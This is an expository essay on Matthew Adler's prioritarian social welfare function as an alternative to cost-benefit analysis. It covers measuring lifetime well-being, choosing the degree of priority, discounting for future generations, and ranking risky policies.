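# Matthew D. Adler's prioritarian method for evaluating policy, and what it implies for future people

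## Why Adler would replace cost-benefit analysis with a social welfare function

Matthew D. Adler, a professor of law, economics, philosophy and public policy at Duke University, studies how governments should compare policies that help some people and hurt others. The dominant tool for this is cost-benefit analysis (CBA), in which an analyst works out how much money each person's gain or loss is worth to that person and adds up the amounts. Adler wants governments to use a social welfare function (SWF) instead, which is a rule for ranking lists of numbers that each represent one person's lifetime well-being, or how well that person's whole life goes. He favours a prioritarian rule, under which a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is.

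Adler came to cost-benefit analysis through administrative law, which governs bodies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency. He clerked for a federal appeals judge in Washington in 1991–92, taught at the University of Pennsylvania from 1995 to 2012 and then moved to Duke (Duke Law, 2026). Since the Reagan administration, presidents have ordered US agencies to test major regulations by cost-benefit analysis. Adler told Abrahamson and Jitendranath (2023), in *What Public Policy Can Be*, that teaching this material got him interested in the subject.

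In *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006), Adler and Eric Posner defended cost-benefit analysis (CBA) but rejected the Kaldor-Hicks test, which economists commonly used to justify it. A policy passes that test if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they ever pay. Adler and Posner argued instead that we can compare well-being between people, that overall well-being matters morally, and that CBA is justified as a rough proxy for it. They also warned against taking preferences at face value, since people can be badly informed, irrational or concerned with something other than their own good.

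Adler later stopped defending cost-benefit analysis as a proxy for well-being. He came to think that if well-being is what matters and we can compare it, we may as well measure it directly. *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012) makes the philosophical case for this at length and adds fairness between people to the aim. *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019) introduces the method to students and to scholars in other fields. *Prioritarianism in Practice* (2022), which he edited with Ole Norheim, applies it to taxation, health policy, risk regulation, education, climate policy and COVID-19, and tests it as an alternative to GDP for judging how a society is doing. *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025) applies it to regulations that reduce people's risk of dying. Adler and Norheim concede in their *Introduction* (2022) to *Prioritarianism in Practice* that prioritarianism has not yet influenced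 official practice.

### How cost-benefit analysis works and where it fails

In a textbook CBA the analyst starts from the status quo and asks, for each person, what sum of money would be equivalent to the policy's effect on that person. Gains go in as positive amounts and losses as negative ones. A policy with a positive total passes. (Where a policy changes someone's chance of dying, the analyst needs a conversion rate from risk to money, the value of statistical life, but the procedure is otherwise the same.)

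A policy might be worth $1,000 to a person with an income of $100,000 and cost a person with an income of $10,000 $900. The net benefit is $100, so the policy passes a cost-benefit test. If well-being is the logarithm of income, so that equal percentage changes in income matter equally, the richer person's well-being rises by ln(101,000/100,000), or about 0.010, and the poorer person's falls by ln(10,000/9,100), or about 0.094. The loss is more than nine times the gain. Under this assumption, the policy would raise total well-being only if it cost the poorer person less than about $99.

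The policy fails even if we simply add up everyone's well-being, with no extra weight for the worse off. The CBA goes wrong by measuring gains and losses in dollars, because, as Adler put it in Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026), "A dollar isn't worth the same to everyone." A utilitarian can therefore accept his complaint against CBA without accepting his case for giving priority to the worse off.

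Adler counts three defences of CBA in his interview with Abrahamson and Jitendranath. One is the Kaldor-Hicks test, which the policy in the example passes because the richer person could pay the other $950 and leave both $50 ahead. But if the payment is made, the policy and payment together make everyone better off, so Kaldor-Hicks isn't needed to justify them. If it isn't made, the mere possibility of payment is a poor reason to impose the loss. Another defence, which Adler and Posner gave, is that CBA roughly tracks well-being, but the example shows that it can do so poorly.

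Adler thinks the best defence of CBA comes from the economist Louis Kaplow, who would have governments use an SWF to design the tax system and CBA for everything else. In the example, the government would adopt the policy and help the poorer person through taxes. Adler does not find this fully persuasive, and he points out that Kaplow already accepts an SWF as the foundation, so they disagree only about which institutions should use which technique. Much then depends on whether the tax change is actually made, because without it the poorer person is again an uncompensated loser.

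CBA can also be repaired by giving different weights to different people's dollars. Dividing each amount in the example by the person's income yields a gain of 0.010 and a loss of 0.090, very close to the logarithmic answer. Adler objects to unweighted CBA but accepts this version. According to Duke Law's *Matthew Adler*, he treats weighted CBA as another way of putting prioritarianism into practice.

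### The parts of the SWF method

In Adler's 2025 book, an SWF analysis starts with a population. In the basic case, this is a finite group of human beings, and the same people exist whatever the government does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), Adler and the philosopher Nils Holtug admit that leaving out animals is a problematic simplification.

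An outcome is a simplified model of a possible world, since nobody could write down a complete description of one. It assigns each person a lifetime bundle of attributes, such as income and health in each year of life. A well-being measure then turns every bundle into a number. Unlike CBA, Adler's method needs numbers that allow comparisons between people, both of levels (is Ann better off than Ben?) and of differences (does Ann gain more than Ben loses?). Adler takes no position on what well-being consists in, so the measure could be based on pleasure, satisfied preferences or a list of objective goods.

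Each outcome is now a list of numbers, and the SWF proper is the rule that ranks the lists. Officials rarely know which outcome a policy will produce, so the last part is a rule for ranking policies as probability distributions over outcomes.

For an outcome with n people, whose lifetime well-being numbers are w₁ to wₙ, the utilitarian score is

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

and the prioritarian score is

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

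where g, the transformation function, is strictly increasing and strictly concave. Increasing means that extra well-being always raises the score. Concave means that the curve flattens as it rises, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. There is only one utilitarian rule, but there is a whole family of prioritarian rules, one for each choice of g.

A case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel shows why the choice of g matters. A parent must move either to a city, where a child with a serious health condition can get treatment, or to a suburb, where a healthy sibling would flourish. Derek Parfit, whose 1991 lecture brought prioritarianism to wide attention among philosophers, assigned numbers to the children's well-being. In the city the healthy child is at 20 and the sick child at 10, and in the suburb they are at 25 and 9. A utilitarian picks the suburb, because its total is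 34 rather than 30. A prioritarian could choose either, depending on how much priority they give to the worse off. If g is the square root, the suburb still wins, 8.00 to 7.63. If g(w) is −1/w, which bends much more sharply, the city wins narrowly, −0.150 to −0.151.

All of this assumes welfarism, the view that only people's well-being affects how good an outcome is. The reviewer of the 2012 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observed that markets, property rights and the rule of law are almost absent from it, and doubted that two teams of economists working separately would reach the same answer, a doubt that extends to CBA. Adler responds by separating the moral evaluation of policies from the question of what the law should tell officials to do. He allows that it might be better for the law to ban officials from using SWFs, depending on what they know and what motivates them. He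 also thinks the method should eventually take account of responsibility, since being badly off through sheer bad luck differs from being badly off through one's own gambles.

### The argument from claims

Adler's main argument for using a concave g starts from the idea of a claim. A person has a claim to whichever of two outcomes is better for them, and no claim if the two are equally good for them. A claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain and the worse off they are. When only two people are affected and their claims conflict, the better outcome is the one that is better for the person with the stronger claim.

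The Pareto principle follows from this account of claims. If some people are better off in one outcome and nobody is worse off, every claim favors that outcome, so it is better. If nobody has a claim, the outcomes are equally good.

Suppose Iris's well-being is at 10 and Juan's is at 2, and the alternative puts Iris at 7 and Juan at 5. Iris has a claim to the first outcome and Juan to the second, and each has 3 units at stake. If levels of well-being matter at all, Juan's claim is stronger, because even his higher level is below Iris's lower one. The alternative is therefore better. This is an instance of the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which moving a fixed amount of well-being from a better-off to a worse-off person, without reversing their ranks, is an improvement. A utilitarian is indifferent because the total is 12 in both outcomes. With the square root as g, the prioritarian score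 rises from 4.58 to 4.88.

These two steps are not equally secure. Utilitarians also accept the Pareto principle, and can agree that larger gains give people stronger claims. But they deny that people's levels of well-being matter as well, which the argument assumes. Adler finds it hard to believe that levels should count for nothing, and gives a further case to show why. Carlos is much better off than Danny under either of two policies, and switching from one to the other would give Carlos slightly more than it would take from Danny. A utilitarian has to favour the switch, however much better off Carlos is.

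Many readers will find that uncomfortable, but their discomfort doesn't settle the question, and Adler leaves it open. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Holtug describe the opposite principle, that the larger gain should take priority in any conflict between two people. They grant that anyone who finds this principle more intuitive than Pigou-Dalton has a direct argument for utilitarianism. A reader can reasonably accept the first step of the argument and reject the second.

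### Why not leximin, sufficientism or egalitarianism?

Someone who accepts Pigou-Dalton still has several rules to choose from. Leximin ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, breaking ties by the second-worst-off, and so on. Adler and Holtug object to it with a medical case. Darsh and a group of other people all have the same serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets occasional tension headaches. A drug can either keep his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Under leximin, Darsh gets the drug even if there are thousands of others. A prioritarian can give Darsh a great deal of extra weight and still favor curing the others.

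Sufficientists set a threshold of well-being and give absolute priority to people below it. The same problem arises at the threshold, where a tiny loss to someone just below it outweighs any gains to any number of people just above it. Above the threshold, sufficientists add up well-being, because they think inequality between the rich and the super-rich is not a moral concern. Adler replies that the case for the Pigou-Dalton principle doesn't obviously stop applying at any particular level of well-being.

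Egalitarians are harder to answer, because they can accept Pigou-Dalton and avoid leximin's absolutism. Adler objects that their ranking of outcomes depends on people the choice does not affect. Suppose an analyst multiplies the lowest well-being number by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, which is one way to account for relative position. Able and Baker can be at 50 and 100, or at 54 and 90. If Rick, who is unaffected, is at 70, the second option scores higher, 392 to 390. If Rick is at 10, the first scores higher, 230 to 228. Parfit similarly objected to judging births by their effect on average well-being, because research into the lives of the ancient Egyptians should not bear on whether to have a child now. For Adler the point is largely practical, since an analyst who uses a prioritarian rule can ignore everyone the policy does not affect, including the dead.

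The philosopher Larry Temkin does not regard this dependence on unaffected people as a fault. He imagines space travellers who could divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet. In one case the planet's inhabitants are worse off than everyone else in the universe, and in the other they are better off, but their own level of well-being and their gain from the asteroid are the same in both. Temkin thinks the travellers should sacrifice more to help in the first case. A prioritarian can answer that the benefit is worth the same in both cases, but that in the second we regret being unable to send the asteroid somewhere needier. Whether that captures the whole intuition is debatable. If the ranking must ignore unaffected people and also satisfy Pigou-Dalton, the Pareto principles, impartiality between persons and a continuity condition (small enough changes in well-being never flip a ranking),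 some version of the prioritarian formula is the only rule that fits.

### The utilitarian reply

Utilitarians have arguments for their view besides a rival intuition about claims. The economist John Harsanyi asked how someone would rank outcomes if they had an equal chance of being each person in them. If they maximise expected well-being, they will rank outcomes by average well-being, which for a fixed population gives the same ranking as total well-being. Prioritarians can reply that a gamble over one's own prospects is the wrong model for conflicts between separate people. Utilitarians also object that, under risk, concern for the worse off can lead to choosing a policy that gives everyone lower expected well-being.

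The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism and utilitarianism differ at all. Relabelling g(w) as "well-being" in any prioritarian score turns the prioritarian into a utilitarian with an unusual measuring scale. Adler replies that the relabelling changes how much people are said to gain and lose, and that a measure of well-being must be plausible independently of how outcomes are ranked. In the two-child case, someone must therefore be able to defend the claim that the healthy child's gain of 5 really is five times the sick child's loss of 1.

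## Measuring lifetime well-being, setting the degree of priority, and weighing later generations

To say that one child's gain is five times another's loss, we need a measure of well-being that doesn't already assume how to trade off the two children. In his 2025 book, Adler builds such a measure from judgments about whole lives. People can say which gambles over lives they would take, and whether one improvement in a life is bigger than another.

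### From a life to a number

The lifetime bundles the analyst starts with also record how long each person lives. If the longest possible life is 100 years and someone dies at 50, their bundle might show consumption and health for years 1 to 50 and the entry "Dead" for years 51 to 100. The choice of attributes depends on the theory of well-being and the available data. Income has no value in itself, but governments collect good figures on it, and it can stand in for the things it buys. Adler admits that nobody has a formal method for balancing accuracy against convenience when choosing attributes.

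To turn bundles into numbers, we can give the worst life under consideration a 0 and the best a 100. If a person is indifferent between a middling life for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best life and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling life gets 70. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences over gambles meet a few consistency conditions. Real preferences often break those conditions, so Adler uses the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed.

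To derive amounts of well-being from preferences over gambles, Adler needs a further assumption, which he calls the Bernoulli axiom. Under this axiom, a life at a given level of well-being is exactly as good for someone as an even chance of a life some amount above that level or the same amount below it. This rules out caution about well-being itself, but people can still be cautious about money. For example, if well-being is the logarithm of income, an even chance of $20,000 or $80,000 a year is worth the same as a certain $40,000, even though the gamble averages $50,000.

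Broome makes the axiom true by definition, because for him an amount of well-being is whatever the gambles reveal. Adler thinks the axiom could be false, since he has another way of getting the numbers. An evaluator can judge directly whether the step from life A to life B is bigger than the step from life C to life D, and if enough of these judgments are consistent, they also yield a scale. This gives Adler's reply to Broome some substance, because "five times as large" then has a meaning that doesn't depend on gambles or on a view about fairness. But making these judgments is hard for the evaluator, because most of us have some practice at choosing between risks and almost none at comparing the gaps between lives.

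### When people want different things

Most climate economists assume that everyone has the same preferences, which would allow one utility function to measure everyone's well-being. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, want to drop this assumption wherever feasible. They describe an alternative that goes back to Harsanyi, called extended preferences, in which the evaluator ranks being one person, with that person's tastes and life, against being another person with theirs.

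Adler puts one firm constraint on this ranking. When two lives come with the same preferences, the evaluator must rank them as those preferences do. If Hana prefers a rich life in poor health to a modest life in good health, the rich life is better for Hana, whatever the evaluator would choose. Each person's own utility numbers therefore survive, and the evaluator can only stretch them and shift them:

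well-being = s × (the person's own utility) + t

where s is positive, and s and t are the same for everyone who shares those preferences.

Suppose Hana's and Leo's utilities each run from 0 for their own worst life to 1 for their own best, and both are now at 0.6. We can't tell from their preferences whether they are equally well off, because doubling all of Leo's numbers would fit his choices just as well. An evaluator who thinks their worst lives are equally bad and their best lives equally good will put both at 0.6. Another evaluator might agree about the worst lives but think Leo's best life is only as good as a life at 0.8 on Hana's scale. That evaluator will put Leo at 0.48 (0.6 × 0.8) and give him priority.

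Adler and Treich say that choosing s and t is a normative decision, so two analysts with identical data on what people want could disagree about who is worse off, and no further data on preferences would resolve the disagreement. Utilitarians face this problem too.

### Why whole lives and not moments

Suppose Mia's well-being is 10 in each half of her life and Jude's is 20 in each half of his. A policy would give Mia 10 and then 20, and Jude 20 and then 10. Someone who considers only well-being at each time, ignoring whose it is, would be indifferent, because there are two tens and two twenties either way. But if lifetime well-being is the sum of the two halves, the policy changes Mia's and Jude's totals from 20 and 40 to 30 each, which is an improvement under the Pigou-Dalton principle.

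Adler argues that many of the things that make a life go well happen over a period rather than at a moment. Achieving something, for example, involves adopting a goal, working towards it and reaching it. Suppose Ahmed adopts one goal today in one scenario and works towards a different goal today in another. We can't say in which scenario he is better off today, because that depends on how each pursuit turns out. Counting his later success towards his well-being today would imply that a pianist's month of dull practice was no sacrifice if the concert went well. Adler grants that hedonists avoid this problem, since pleasures and pains do happen at moments.

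Adler's argument from fairness also applies to hedonists. Taking something from Keith this year so that he has more next year is a question of prudence, but taking it from Keith to give to Jarrell is a question of justice between people. A prioritarian who applies g to moments has to treat the two transfers alike whenever the well-being levels and the amounts transferred match, and ignore how Keith and Jarrell fare during the rest of their lives. Adler limits this argument to beings with a sense of their own past and future. A farmer who can feed only one of two hungry cows needn't ask which ate better last month, because a cow can't see last month's meals as making up for today's hunger.

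Parfit suggested that a child may be so loosely connected to the adult they will become that burdening the child for the adult's sake is a little like burdening one person to benefit another. Adler replies that the adult can still recognise the childhood as their own, and that a measure of lifetime well-being could assign lower scores to lives that lack psychological unity.

The philosopher Dennis McKerlie points out that relieving someone's intense pain can seem more important than a larger reduction in milder pain at another time in the same life. Adler thinks the measure of well-being can account for part of this intuition. If well-being in a given year is the square root of the amount of some good, raising that amount from 9 to 19 adds 1.36 to well-being, while raising it from 25 to 35 adds only 0.92, so the same help does more in a bad year. This handles McKerlie's case if relieving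 the intense pain is the larger benefit to the person. It won't persuade someone who thinks that relief is the smaller benefit but still matters more.

### How much priority, and measured from where

Adler's preferred family of prioritarian rules, the Atkinson SWFs, sets the transformation function with a single number, γ:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or g(w) = ln w when γ = 1

At γ = 0 this is utilitarianism, and as γ grows without limit it approaches leximin. If one person is K times as well off as another, a small gain to the worse-off person counts K^γ times as much as the same gain to the better-off one. For people with well-being levels of 20 and 80, the worse-off person's gain counts twice as much at γ = 0.5, four times as much at γ = 1 and sixteen times as much at γ = 2.

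Suppose policy P would raise the person at 20 by 5, and policy Q would raise the person at 80 by 10. The table shows how much each policy adds to the social score.

| Rule | P | Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5 | 10 | Q |
| Atkinson, γ = 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.09 | Q |
| Atkinson, γ = 1 | 0.223 | 0.118 | P |
| Atkinson, γ = 1, after adding 100 to every number | 0.041 | 0.054 | Q |

The switch from Q to P comes at a γ of about 0.52. Adler and Treich insist that γ expresses a moral view about inequality, so an analyst can't infer it from how cautious people are about their own incomes. They instead recommend thought experiments, such as asking how much the person at 80 should be prepared to lose so that the person at 20 can gain one unit.

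The last row of the table, where 100 is added to every number, raises a problem for the Atkinson rule. The addition leaves all comparisons of levels and differences unchanged, and makes no difference to a utilitarian. But the Atkinson rule responds to ratios, which do change, since 80 is four times 20 while 180 is only one and a half times 120. The gambles described above do not fix the zero of the scale, so the analyst has to choose a life that counts as zero.

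Adler and Treich suggest putting the zero at or below the worst life in the outcomes being compared. For consumption, this means at or below what a person needs to stay alive. They accept that others may contest this, since it can produce odd ratios between ordinary lives. The choice of zero has large effects. Suppose well-being is the logarithm of consumption, γ is 1, and two people consume $10,000 and $100,000 a year. With the zero at $1,000, an extra dollar for the poorer person counts 20 times as much as one for the richer person. With the zero at $5,000, it counts about 43 times as much. For a utilitarian, it counts 10 times as much in both cases.

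Adler accepts this drawback because the Atkinson rules are the only prioritarian rules whose rankings stay the same when we multiply everyone's well-being by the same positive number. He thinks a rule should have this property because such a multiplication preserves all the information about levels, differences and ratios, which leaves no basis for a different ranking.

### Nebel's objection

In *Utils and Shmutils*, Nebel (2021) argues that Adler should give up the Atkinson rules. His first objection concerns lives so full of suffering that they are worth not living. These lives have negative well-being if zero marks a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living. At γ = 0.5, the formula requires taking the square root of a negative number. At γ = 3, it gives a score, but that score rises as a miserable person's life gets worse. At γ = 2/3, it favours transfers from the more miserable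 to the less miserable.

Setting the zero at the worst possible life would avoid negative numbers, but Nebel doubts that there is a worst possible life, since it always seems possible to add more suffering. The analyst could instead reset the zero for each decision, at the lowest level anyone reaches under any option. But then adding an option that nobody would take can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can give both of them 1 unit or give Bob alone 3. With γ = 0.5, helping both ranks higher, (1, 1) over (0, 3). Now add a third option that would make each of them 100 units worse off. The zero drops by 100, the first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and helping Bob alone now ranks higher.

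The Kolm-Pollak rules, another prioritarian family, also work with negative numbers. They use g(w) = −e^(−λw), where λ is a positive constant. Adding 100 to everyone's well-being never changes the ranking, so the choice of zero doesn't matter. In the example with people at 20 and 80, λ = 0.01 selects Q and λ = 0.05 selects P, both before and after the addition. Adler rejects these rules because multiplying everyone's well-being by the same number can change the ranking. Nebel proves that such multiplication can change the ranking under any prioritarian rule that covers both positive and negative levels.

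He thinks Adler confuses two meanings of "multiplying by the same number". One is a change of units, like going from kilograms to grams, which shouldn't affect a ranking. The other is a real change in which everyone becomes twice as well off, and there is no obvious reason why that couldn't affect a ranking. The two look identical only if we treat levels of well-being as bare numbers, but those levels are quantities with a unit. Someone can say that a tree doubles in height every year without implying that the year is the one correct unit of time. Similarly, λ can be a quantity "per unit of well-being", and its number changes along with the unit, so the ranking stays the same.

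I find this persuasive but limited. In the 2025 book, Adler again requires equivalent measures of well-being to give the same ranking. Nebel accepts that requirement, but they disagree about which measures are equivalent. Adler could reply that only ratios of well-being matter morally. Nebel grants that this might be true, but it would need a moral argument, which facts about measurement can't supply. But a Kolm-Pollak analyst has to say how large a gap in well-being between two actual lives justifies a given degree of priority, which looks about as hard as choosing the zero point.

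### Later generations

Applying this method to climate policy means comparing people who live centuries apart. With the population held fixed, Adler and Treich refuse to give anyone's well-being less weight because it comes later. Discounting well-being by 1% a year would make a person living a century from now count for 37% as much as a person living today. That conflicts with impartiality, which requires that it not matter who occupies which position.

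Economists have defended such a discount in several ways. The Stern Review, a report on climate economics for the British government, used a small one to reflect the chance that humanity dies out. Adler and Treich answer that climate change may itself alter that chance, so analysts should model the risk of extinction explicitly. William Nordhaus, who built one of the main climate-economy models, infers a discount from observed returns on capital, since people who didn't discount would save far more. Adler and Treich reply that we can't infer how much we ought to save from how much we do save. But they accept that a government may rationally balance this impartial standard against the interests of its own citizens.

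Discounting future *consumption* is another matter, because an extra dollar usually does less for a richer person. Write w(c) for the well-being that consumption c produces. A prioritarian values a small extra amount of consumption at

g′(w) × w′(c)

which is the weight on well-being at that level times the well-being the extra consumption produces. When consumption grows by 1%, w′(c) falls by η%, where η is the elasticity of marginal utility. Well-being itself rises by ε%, its elasticity with respect to consumption. In the Atkinson case g′(w) is w^(−γ), so it falls by γε%. The value of extra consumption therefore falls by about (η + γε)% for each 1% of growth:

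discount rate = growth × (η + γε)

If well-being is proportional to the square root of consumption, η and ε are both 0.5. With 2% annual consumption growth, the discount rate is 2% a year for a prioritarian with γ = 1 and 1% for a utilitarian, for whom γ = 0. After a century of growth at that rate, people consume about 7.2 times as much as people today. The prioritarian then gives a $100 loss to one of them the same weight as a $14 loss to someone today, while the utilitarian gives it the same weight as a $37 loss.

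The discount rate depends on the zero point through ε. If well-being is the logarithm of consumption, η is 1 and ε is 1 divided by the logarithm of the ratio of consumption to the zero level. With 2% growth and γ = 1, the rate is about 2.9% when consumption is ten times the zero level and 4.9% when it is twice the zero level. Adler and Treich treat the rate as the same over any length of time, but with logarithmic well-being this is only an approximation, because ε shrinks as people get richer and the rate falls towards the utilitarian 2%.

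The same reasoning applies to the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Adler and Treich show that if later generations are better off than we are, and neither method discounts for time, the prioritarian figure is lower than the utilitarian one. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the worse off, who in this case are the present generation, so it favours weaker climate policy than utilitarianism does.

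The result reverses if later people are poorer. If consumption shrinks by 1% a year, the same square-root numbers give a prioritarian discount rate of −1% and a utilitarian rate of −0.5%. Both therefore count a dollar lost later as worse than a dollar lost now, the prioritarian more so. A utilitarian who also discounts well-being by 1% a year matches the prioritarian's 2% rate when consumption grows by 2%, but still has a rate of +0.5% in the shrinking economy, and so gives less weight to a dollar lost later even though the people losing it are poorer than we are.

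Some people may also stay poor even as average consumption grows. In the same square-root example, a $100 loss to someone who consumes a quarter as much as the people paying for the policy counts as $200 for the utilitarian and $400 for the prioritarian, regardless of the century in which that person lives.

Adler and Treich test the effect of such inequality in a model with two periods and two people in each, where well-being is proportional to consumption. The people in the first period share equally, and anything they invest doubles by the second period. With γ = 2, the best plan gives the second period 1.4 times the first period's total consumption if the later pair also share equally. If one of them will get only a tenth of the second period's total, the figure rises to 2.4 times, because the planner saves more to help that person. With γ = 0.5, the same inequality cuts the best figure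 from 4 times to 3.2, because so much of what the planner saves would go to someone already well off. A planner who cares about inequality may therefore save more or less in response to future inequality, depending on γ.

The weight on later people becomes extreme if some of them might fall close to the zero point. Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" in climate economics arises because, under common assumptions, the value of extra consumption goes to infinity as consumption approaches zero. A utilitarian can avoid this result by choosing a well-being function that keeps that value finite. Adler and Treich suspect that the problem is harder to avoid for an Atkinson prioritarian, who gives infinite weight to a person at the zero point, wherever that point is set.

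## Ranking risky policies and valuing the prevention of deaths

To rank risky policies, a prioritarian has to decide whether to apply g to each person's expected well-being or to the well-being each person ends up with.

Suppose the outcome of policy P for two people, Nora and Sam, depends on a coin toss. Heads gives Nora a well-being level of 90 and Sam a level of 10, and tails does the reverse. Policy S gives both a level of 48 for certain. Let g be the square root function.

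Ex ante prioritarianism calculates each person's expected well-being, applies g to it, and adds up the results. Nora and Sam each have an expected well-being of 50 under P, so P scores 2√50, or 14.14, and ranks above S, which scores 2√48, or 13.86. Ex post prioritarianism applies g to each person's well-being in each possible outcome, adds up the results for that outcome, and then takes the expectation across outcomes. P scores √90 + √10, or 12.65, whichever way the coin lands, so S ranks higher.

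Each rule violates a principle that is hard to give up. Under Dominance, a policy is worse if its outcome will be worse whatever happens. The ex ante rule violates this by picking P, even though a prioritarian thinks 90 and 10 is a worse outcome than 48 each, and P gives 90 and 10 whichever way the coin lands. Under ex ante Pareto, a policy is better if it gives everyone higher expected well-being. The ex post rule violates this by picking S, even though Nora and Sam each have expected well-being 2 higher under P. Utilitarians pick P without violating either principle, because total well-being is 100 under P on both heads and tails, compared with 96 under S.

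### Why Adler accepts the ex post rule

Adler chooses the ex post rule. *Matthew D. Adler* (Voorhoeve 2013), a review of the 2012 book, explains why. Adler thinks it a basic principle of rationality that a decision-maker should choose S now if she knows she would prefer it after learning how the coin had landed, whichever way it landed. Nora and Sam both favour P beforehand, but only because neither knows who will lose. Once the coin lands, one is 42 better off than under S and the other is 38 worse off, so they no longer agree.

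Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Ex-ante prioritarianism violates sequential ex-ante pareto* that the ex ante rule can also leave people worse off by its own standard when choices come in sequence. Suppose the government picks P and, after the coin lands, can still switch to giving Nora and Sam 47 each. With the uncertainty gone, the ex ante rule favours switching (13.71 to 12.65). Nora and Sam then end up with 47 each, when they could have had 48 each for certain from the start.

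Utilitarians reply that Adler has given up the wrong principle. Harsanyi proved that if a government maximises expected value, treats people alike and always agrees with people's expectations when they are unanimous, it must rank policies by total expected well-being. Given the Bernoulli axiom, which ties amounts of well-being to gambles, this rules out a concave g. A prioritarian who wants to maximise expected value must therefore overrule unanimous expectations in some cases, and a utilitarian will ask who is supposed to benefit from that.

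Voorhoeve developed a different objection, first with the philosopher Michael Otsuka and later with the economist Marc Fleurbaey. It starts from a choice that affects only one person. In a version of his case on a 100-point scale, Arthur and Bob are both at 80, and a coin toss would either raise Arthur to 100 or lower him to 61, without affecting Bob. The gamble raises Arthur's expected well-being to 80.5. But with the square root as g, it lowers his expected transformed well-being from 8.94 to 8.91, so the ex post rule ranks it below leaving him at 80. Voorhoeve thinks a view based on people's claims should favor the gamble, since nobody's interests conflict with Arthur's. Adler's full-information argument doesn't help here, because the gamble turns out better for Arthur on heads and worse on tails.

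In a second version of the gamble, heads moves Bob to 100 and tails moves Arthur to 61. The possible lists of well-being numbers are the same as before, so the ex post rule gives the same score. Voorhoeve finds this gamble harder to justify, because Arthur bears a risk only so that Bob has a chance to gain. He concludes that Adler's rule does not reflect the difference between trade-offs within one life and trade-offs between lives, which Adler used to argue against utilitarianism.

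This is a serious objection, but anyone who always sides with the one affected person must give up either Dominance or the assumption that "better than" is transitive. In S, Nora and Sam are both at 48. Replacing Nora's 48 with the coin toss between 90 and 10 affects only her and raises her expectation. Then replacing Sam's 48 with the same toss, reversed, affects only him and raises his expectation. The result is P. If each step is an improvement, P is better than S by transitivity. But S is better whether the coin lands heads or tails, so by Dominance S is better than P.

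### When people share one fate

In the original coin toss, one person did well whenever the other did badly. Suppose instead that heads puts both Nora and Sam at 90 and tails puts both at 10. The ex post score is still 12.65. The rule ranks this policy equally with one that leaves one of them at 90 and the other at 10, because it evaluates each person's prospects separately and adds the results, without accounting for how those prospects are linked.

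Some prioritarians find that hard to accept. The shared toss gives both Nora and Sam higher expectations than a certain 48 for Nora and 47 for Sam, and it leaves them equal however it lands, but the ex post rule ranks the certain, unequal result higher (13.78 to 12.65). Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, shows that prioritarianism as ordinarily defined is compatible with favouring policies that raise everyone's expectations and increase equality. The ranking here results from the ex post treatment of risk, and a prioritarian could treat risk differently.

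Fleurbaey has proposed one way to do so. His rule finds each outcome's equally-distributed equivalent, the level of well-being that would be exactly as good if everyone had it, and ranks policies by the expected value of that level. If both people are at 90 the equivalent is 90, and if both are at 10 it is 10, so the shared toss scores 50. If one is at 90 and the other at 10, the equivalent is only 40, the square of the average of √90 and √10. S scores 48. The rule therefore satisfies Dominance, and it also follows people's expected well-being when everyone is equally well off in each outcome.

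In the 2012 book Adler expressed some sympathy for Fleurbaey's proposal. Voorhoeve objects that Adler can't consistently adopt it, since it treats equal and unequal outcomes differently and Adler denies that inequality is unfair in itself. The proposal would also prevent the analyst from ignoring people whom neither policy affects. Suppose a third, unaffected person is added to the comparison between the shared toss and S. The toss ranks higher if that person is at 4 (28.3 to 27.9), but S ranks higher if that person is at 100 (63.2 to 61.4).

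In *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (2025), Adler, Walter Bossert, Susumu Cato and Kohei Kamaga extend to risk the principle that unaffected people should not influence how policies are ranked. They call the resulting axiom prospect independence of the unconcerned, and base ex post versions of both views on it. In his own 2025 book, Adler stresses how much work this kind of independence saves, because the analyst needs only a list of the prospects each affected person faces, not the probability of every possible combination of individual outcomes.

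Suppose 10,000 people each have a 1% chance of dying this year. The deaths might be scattered, with about 100 people dying, or there might be a 1% chance of a single disaster that kills everyone. If nothing else differs, the ex post rule, utilitarianism and CBA all rank the two cases equally. The equally-distributed-equivalent rule ranks the single disaster as better, because it leaves no survivors among the 10,000 who are better off than the victims. None of these rules supports the view that a catastrophe is worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths.

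Usually something else does differ. A disaster can ruin the health and livelihoods of people who survive it, and Adler's method counts those losses. If Darsh's health depends on whether Mario survives, the analyst assigns a probability to each combination of their fates and works out each man's prospects. But the method as described so far holds the population fixed, so it doesn't account for the future people whom an extinction would prevent from existing.

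### What it is worth to prevent a death

Suppose that if a 20-year-old dies now, her lifetime well-being will be 20, and if a 60-year-old dies now, his will be 60. Saving either would raise that person's lifetime well-being to 80. The gains are 60 and 20, so a utilitarian counts saving the 20-year-old as three times as valuable. For a prioritarian who uses the square root as g, the gains are 4.47 and 1.20, a ratio of about 3.7. The prioritarian gives the 20-year-old extra weight because she would be worse off than the 60-year-old if she died now.

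To see the effect of income, compare her with another 20-year-old whose life is twice as good at every stage, so that saving him takes him from 40 to 160. For a utilitarian, saving him is worth twice as much. Under the Atkinson rule it is worth 2^(1−γ) times as much. That is 1.41 times at γ = 0.5, the same at γ = 1, and half as much at γ = 2. So the rule favours the richer person when γ is below 1 and the poorer person when it is above 1. (As before, this depends on where zero is.)

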